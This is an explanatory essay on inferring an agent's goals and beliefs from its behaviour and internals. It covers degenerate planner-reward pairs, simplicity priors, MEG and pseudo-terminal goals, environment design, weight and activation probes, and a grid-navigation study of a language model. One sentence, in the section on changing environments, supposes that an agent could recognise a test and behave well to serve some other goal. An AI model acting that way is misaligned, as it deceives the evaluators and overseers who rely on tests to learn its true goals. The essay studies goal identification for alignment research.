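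Most people would choose the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs *degenerate*. The greedy planner's reward is Shah's trivial utility function, and the anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward, so the two changes cancel. The same double negation produces the bottom row. For any planner *p*, we can define a planner −*p* that treats *R* as *p* would treat −*R*, so −*p* with reward −*R* produces the same policy as *p* with reward *R*.

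The choice matters to anyone who wants to help. A friend who accepted the top row might stop calling on gym nights, while one who accepted the bottom row would call more often. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Does simplicity pick the right pair?

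Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that a penalty on description length, which dealt with targets chosen after the fact, fails here.

They can prove the first step. No planner-reward pair can have a much shorter description than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs have descriptions only slightly longer than the policy's, because each consists of the policy and a short wrapper. Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the instruction "run this planner on this reward" takes 10, and the wrapper takes 30. Then every pair takes at least 999,990 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,030. The argument holds in any language that can express the wrapper briefly.

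The second step is that the intended pair, the one people would endorse, is much longer than this minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann label this a conjecture and give three reasons for it:

- The intended pair contains information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain nothing like this. By their own rewards, the greedy and indifferent planners never make a mistake, and the anti-greedy planner makes the same one at every step.
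- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Judgments differ between cultures, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions, so an intended pair also contains information about whoever is judging.
- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, without success.

One critic replied that these reasons show only that the intended pair is complicated. The policy is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might be "run the intended planner on the intended reward". In that case, the intended pair takes 999,990 bits in the example above. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they contain the intended pair plus some extra code, which makes them 40 bits longer. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so even this small difference favours the intended pair by about a trillion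 to one.

Armstrong answered with an analogy: a compressed file containing a picture and a second, unrelated one has to be bigger than a compressed file containing only the first. Similarly, the intended pair yields both the policy and a detailed account of the agent's mistakes, so it should be longer than a description of the policy alone. The critic objected that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner, the account of the mistakes adds no length. Armstrong accepted that there might be a short way to derive the mistakes from the policy, but pointed out that nobody has found one.

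The conjecture remains unproved, as the critic says. But the alternative requires that people work by running a planner on a reward, which even the critic doubted. The shortest description of a human probably has many parts, and we would have to argue about which of them count as wants.

For simpler machines the alternative is often true. If a delivery robot has a route-finding program and a stored address, the program and the address are probably the shortest description of what it does, and simplicity will eliminate the degenerate pairs but not the negated pair. "Take the route with the highest score" is as long as "take the route with the lowest score", and giving the address a score of 1 takes as many symbols as giving everywhere else a score of 1. The critic noted that anyone can add a double negative to a theory in physics too, and nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless there.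 But physicists use such a theory as a whole, so the double negative doesn't change its predictions. An observer who wants to know a machine's goal has to separate the goal from the rest of the pair, and the goal in the negated pair is the opposite of the true one.

### Asking people, and other assumptions

The gym-goer might say, "If I were more sensible, I'd be exercising now." One commenter thought that such remarks would exclude the degenerate pairs, because the remarks are about the split between planner and reward. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour. The remark counts as evidence about the reward only if we assume that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind.

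Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and say that no amount of observation can supply them. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. But a few assumptions are not enough. Armstrong wrote that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but would leave others that are almost as degenerate. Excluding those too would more or less mean writing out the intended pair by hand.

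Simplicity still seems to have some role. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, chooses ineffective charities and always gives in public. We could say that he cares and add an excuse for each of these facts, or that he wants others to think he cares. The critic suggested that many of us would believe the second explanation because it needs no excuses.

### Do very capable agents have nearly unique goals?

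Kosoy's measure *g* avoids the negated pair by requiring the agent to be good at what it pursues. A policy has a high *g* for a utility function only if no simple policy does as well. For example, a policy that is excellent at getting someone fit is terrible at getting them unfit. Lying on the sofa would make them less fit and is very easy to describe, so the policy's *g* for "getting unfit" is low. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the normative assumption is that the agent is competent.

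Kosoy conjectured that with this assumption, sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, and presented the conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's view. Suppose a policy has a *g* above some threshold for a utility function *U* and a prior ζ, and also for a rival utility function and prior. Let π* be the best policy for the original pair and π̃* the best policy for the rival pair. The conjecture is that, for any small number ε, a high enough threshold guarantees

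$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}^{\tilde{\pi}^*}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}^{\pi^*}[U] - \varepsilon$$

So if we worked out the wrong goal and then pursued it perfectly, we would still do almost as well by the right one.

A commenter objected that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, in which case behaviour can't reveal which is correct. Kosoy replied that the aim was to act well on the agent's behalf, which may not require identifying its utility function. For example, we might observe an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows, and work out what it would do with more. Kosoy added that the formal statement was probably false, although another version might work. Even a correct version might apply only to agents far more capable than any we have observed.

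### What Alice believes

Beliefs cause much the same trouble as planners. People have misled Alice, the painting lover, about what her button does. Whether she presses it depends on both what she wants and what she believes the button does.

| Alice's attitude to paintings | What she believes the button does | Does she press it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes them | Creates them | Yes |
| Likes them | Destroys them | No |
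| Dislikes them | Creates them | No |
| Dislikes them | Destroys them | Yes |

The top and bottom rows predict the same behaviour because the reversals of Alice's goal and belief cancel out. An observer who knows what the button does, and assumes that Alice knows too, will choose the bottom row. Kosoy's penalty for unusual beliefs doesn't help, because it is probably about the same for "creates" and "destroys", and neither does the conjecture, because both versions of Alice favour pressing the button. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the commenter who invented Alice regards this as a case of *ontology identification*, the problem of finding the terms in which an agent describes the world.

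If we know one half, we can often find the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents whose utility function is known. Imagine a doctor with two drugs. Drug A works only on patients of type 1 and drug B only on type 2, and the doctor can't tell the types apart. We change the proportion of type 1 patients, tell the doctor each time, and see which drug the doctor prescribes. If the doctor switches from B to A when the proportion reaches 40%, then at that point the drugs must seem equally good:

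$$0.4 \times (\text{cure rate of A}) = 0.6 \times (\text{cure rate of B})$$

So the doctor believes that B is two-thirds as effective on B's patients as A is on A's patients. With enough experiments like this, Richens and Everitt can recover the whole causal model that a perfect agent uses, apart from rare exceptions such as exact ties. If the agent makes small mistakes, they can recover the model approximately.

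We had to know that the doctor wants to cure people, because a poisoner with the opposite beliefs about both drugs would switch at the same point. Levine says that recovering goals and beliefs together is impossible even in principle without further assumptions.

We could try changing Alice's beliefs. If we show her a pile of shredded paintings and she stops pressing the button, she probably liked paintings. We also have to assume that she understands what she sees and trusts it more than a lifetime of contrary evidence.

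### Means can score higher than ends

When we suspect that an agent has several goals, we can't safely assume that the one it pursues most strongly is its terminal goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that shows why.

Suppose a decision *D* affects a later target *T* only through some intermediate variables *S*. More exactly, once we know *S*, learning *D* tells us nothing more about *T*. Then the policy's MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, satisfies

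$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \;\le\; \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

We can see why by taking any utility function on *T* and giving each state of *S* the average utility that follows from it. Since the decision affects *T* only through *S*, every policy has the same expected utility as before. The new utility function therefore makes the same predictions and gets the same score, so the best function on *S* scores at least as high as the best one on *T*.

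For example, a robot can take a red key, a blue key or neither, and both keys open the same chest. The robot's MEG, in nats, is as follows.

| What the robot does | Toward an open chest | Toward particular keys |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the red key | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Takes the red or blue key equally often | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chooses at random among all three options | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the top row may take the red key only because someone always leaves it nearer the door. If we chose the goal with the highest score, we would conclude that the robot's goal is to get red keys. As a goal, the chest can score as high as the keys but never higher.

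MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate variables *pseudo-terminal goals*. They see the theorem as useful because it lets us detect goal-directedness without looking far into the future. An agent pursuing an outcome next week will already seem to be pursuing something tomorrow. But this also means that strong optimization toward tomorrow's state is weak evidence that the agent wants that state for its own sake.

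The theorem doesn't apply when the agent wants different means in different circumstances. In Yudkowsky's example, you pocket your car keys only if the shop has chocolate. Suppose it has none on half of all days. The goal "having the keys in your pocket" then has a MEG of zero, because no fixed attitude to the keys predicts what you do with them. "Having chocolate" scores 0.35 nats, because it predicts your choice perfectly on days when the shop has chocolate but not at all on the other days, when you can't get any. If the shop never ran out, you would always pocket the keys, and both goals would score 0.69 nats.

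You can therefore distinguish a means from an end better by breaking the connection between them than by comparing their scores. If you stop bothering with the keys once they no longer lead to chocolate, they were only a means.

### Choosing the environment

An experimenter who can break one connection can usually change other things too. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much we could learn about an agent's rewards if we could design its environments. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour.)

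They separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is that the zero and unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, as with any utility function, so it doesn't matter which version we find. The second arises when two rewards recommend the same behaviour in one environment but not in others. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little less than *x* and pass through *y* when that adds no steps.

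The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. The agent goes to *y* instead if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. If each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 20%, this would mean *y* is worth at least about a fifth as much as *x*, because *y* can be as little as 7 steps closer and 0.8<sup>7</sup> is 0.21.

If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, 21 experiments are enough to measure how much an agent values each of 100 states. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. One experiment tests all 50 pairs and eliminates half of the candidates, so seven experiments find the best state, and another seven find the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying and a lottery between the best and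 worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's value, as they did for the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Each experiment halves the possible range of every state's value, so seven more give all the values to within 1%.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. They therefore recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

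All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. If an agent always chose what it liked least, we would not detect this in the 21 experiments, and we would infer the opposite of its true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity they describe can therefore remain no matter how many environments we use. Even if we assume optimal behaviour, we can never rule out that the agent values everything equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

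Without the assumption, failures are hard to interpret. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. If we insist that it acts optimally, no temperature preference fits its behaviour with both the heater and the air conditioner. We could say that it never had a goal, or that, like Alice, it has a false belief about what its button does. Its behaviour doesn't favour the second description, and the first is simpler.

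Changing the environment also helps rule out goals that fit the behaviour only by coincidence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after such changes, whereas a spurious one predicts well only where it coincides with the true goal. They leave the details to future work. However, an agent may recognize a test and behave well because that serves some other goal.

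### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour fits several goals, we could look for the goal in its internals. MacDermott and colleagues think this might show which variables the goal involves, and they plan to test utility functions that depend on a neural network's internal states.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work any better than measuring behaviour. Two systems can pursue the same goal using completely different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. That case seems manageable, since we could replace the cheese with yellow soap and see what the mouse does. But someone who looked only inside the mouse would learn that it was looking for something yellow without learning that cheese was involved.

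El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks how far an animal has progressed through a task, whichever goal it is heading for. If artificial agents work like this too, we could understand the mechanism that guides them without finding a representation of any particular goal.

To test the idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting data points into two groups. They then trained a second program, a *probe*, to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

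This conclusion is too strong. The weights determine everything a network does, so they must contain the information. We could recover it by running each network on examples of both tasks and seeing which it gets right. In the experiment, the probes couldn't read it from a list of numbers, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the fault may lie in the probes themselves. Raw weights are hard to read partly because the same network can appear in many forms. We can list the units in a hidden layer of ten in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does. Most probing research avoids this problem by reading a single network's internal activity while it runs. The networks in this experiment also only sorted data. They took no actions and had no environment to steer, so "goal" here means the task a network learned.

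### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes of a network's activity. The agent is OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which receives the whole grid as text, including walls and a goal square, and moves one square at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid.

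On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. On open grids every move was optimal, but on the most maze-like ones only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. If the model had merely preferred some direction, such as up, these changes should have affected its results.

The researchers then added a key. In one version, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another, they removed the door, so the key was useless.

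| | Door present | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Picks up the key | 100% | 17% |

This is the same kind of test as the empty chocolate shop. The model usually ignored the key once it had no use, which suggests that the key was mainly a means. But the model still went for the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that this comes from its training data, in which keys often mean progress in a game. The recorded moves are consistent with a weak second goal, a habit or a mistaken belief that the key might be useful.

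Probes can help identify a model's beliefs. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a move, and trained a small neural network to predict from it what was in each square. This probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The resulting maps were blurred, but even on the largest grids, the predicted positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

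The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the decoded map and found that, on average, 58% would have been optimal moves if that map were correct. We would expect this from an agent like Alice, who pursues her goal with inaccurate beliefs. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some wrong moves would be optimal on any inaccurate map by coincidence. The model's behaviour overall also fit the true map slightly better, with 87% of its moves optimal on the true map and 82.5% on the decoded one.

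The researchers used another probe to try to read the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to read. From activity recorded before reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The researchers think the model shifts from representing the whole grid to choosing its next move.

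A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. If the model relied on that activity, its moves should have changed. The moves changed when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once at certain points in the text, but not when they replaced it in a single layer at the points they had probed. The researchers therefore haven't established that the decoded maps guide the model's moves.

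To use the probes, the researchers also had to know what to look for. They had given the model its goal in the prompt and trained the map probe on examples labelled "goal". To find a goal that nobody had assigned, they would first need a list of candidate goals to train probes for, just as Orseau and colleagues needed a list of balloons.
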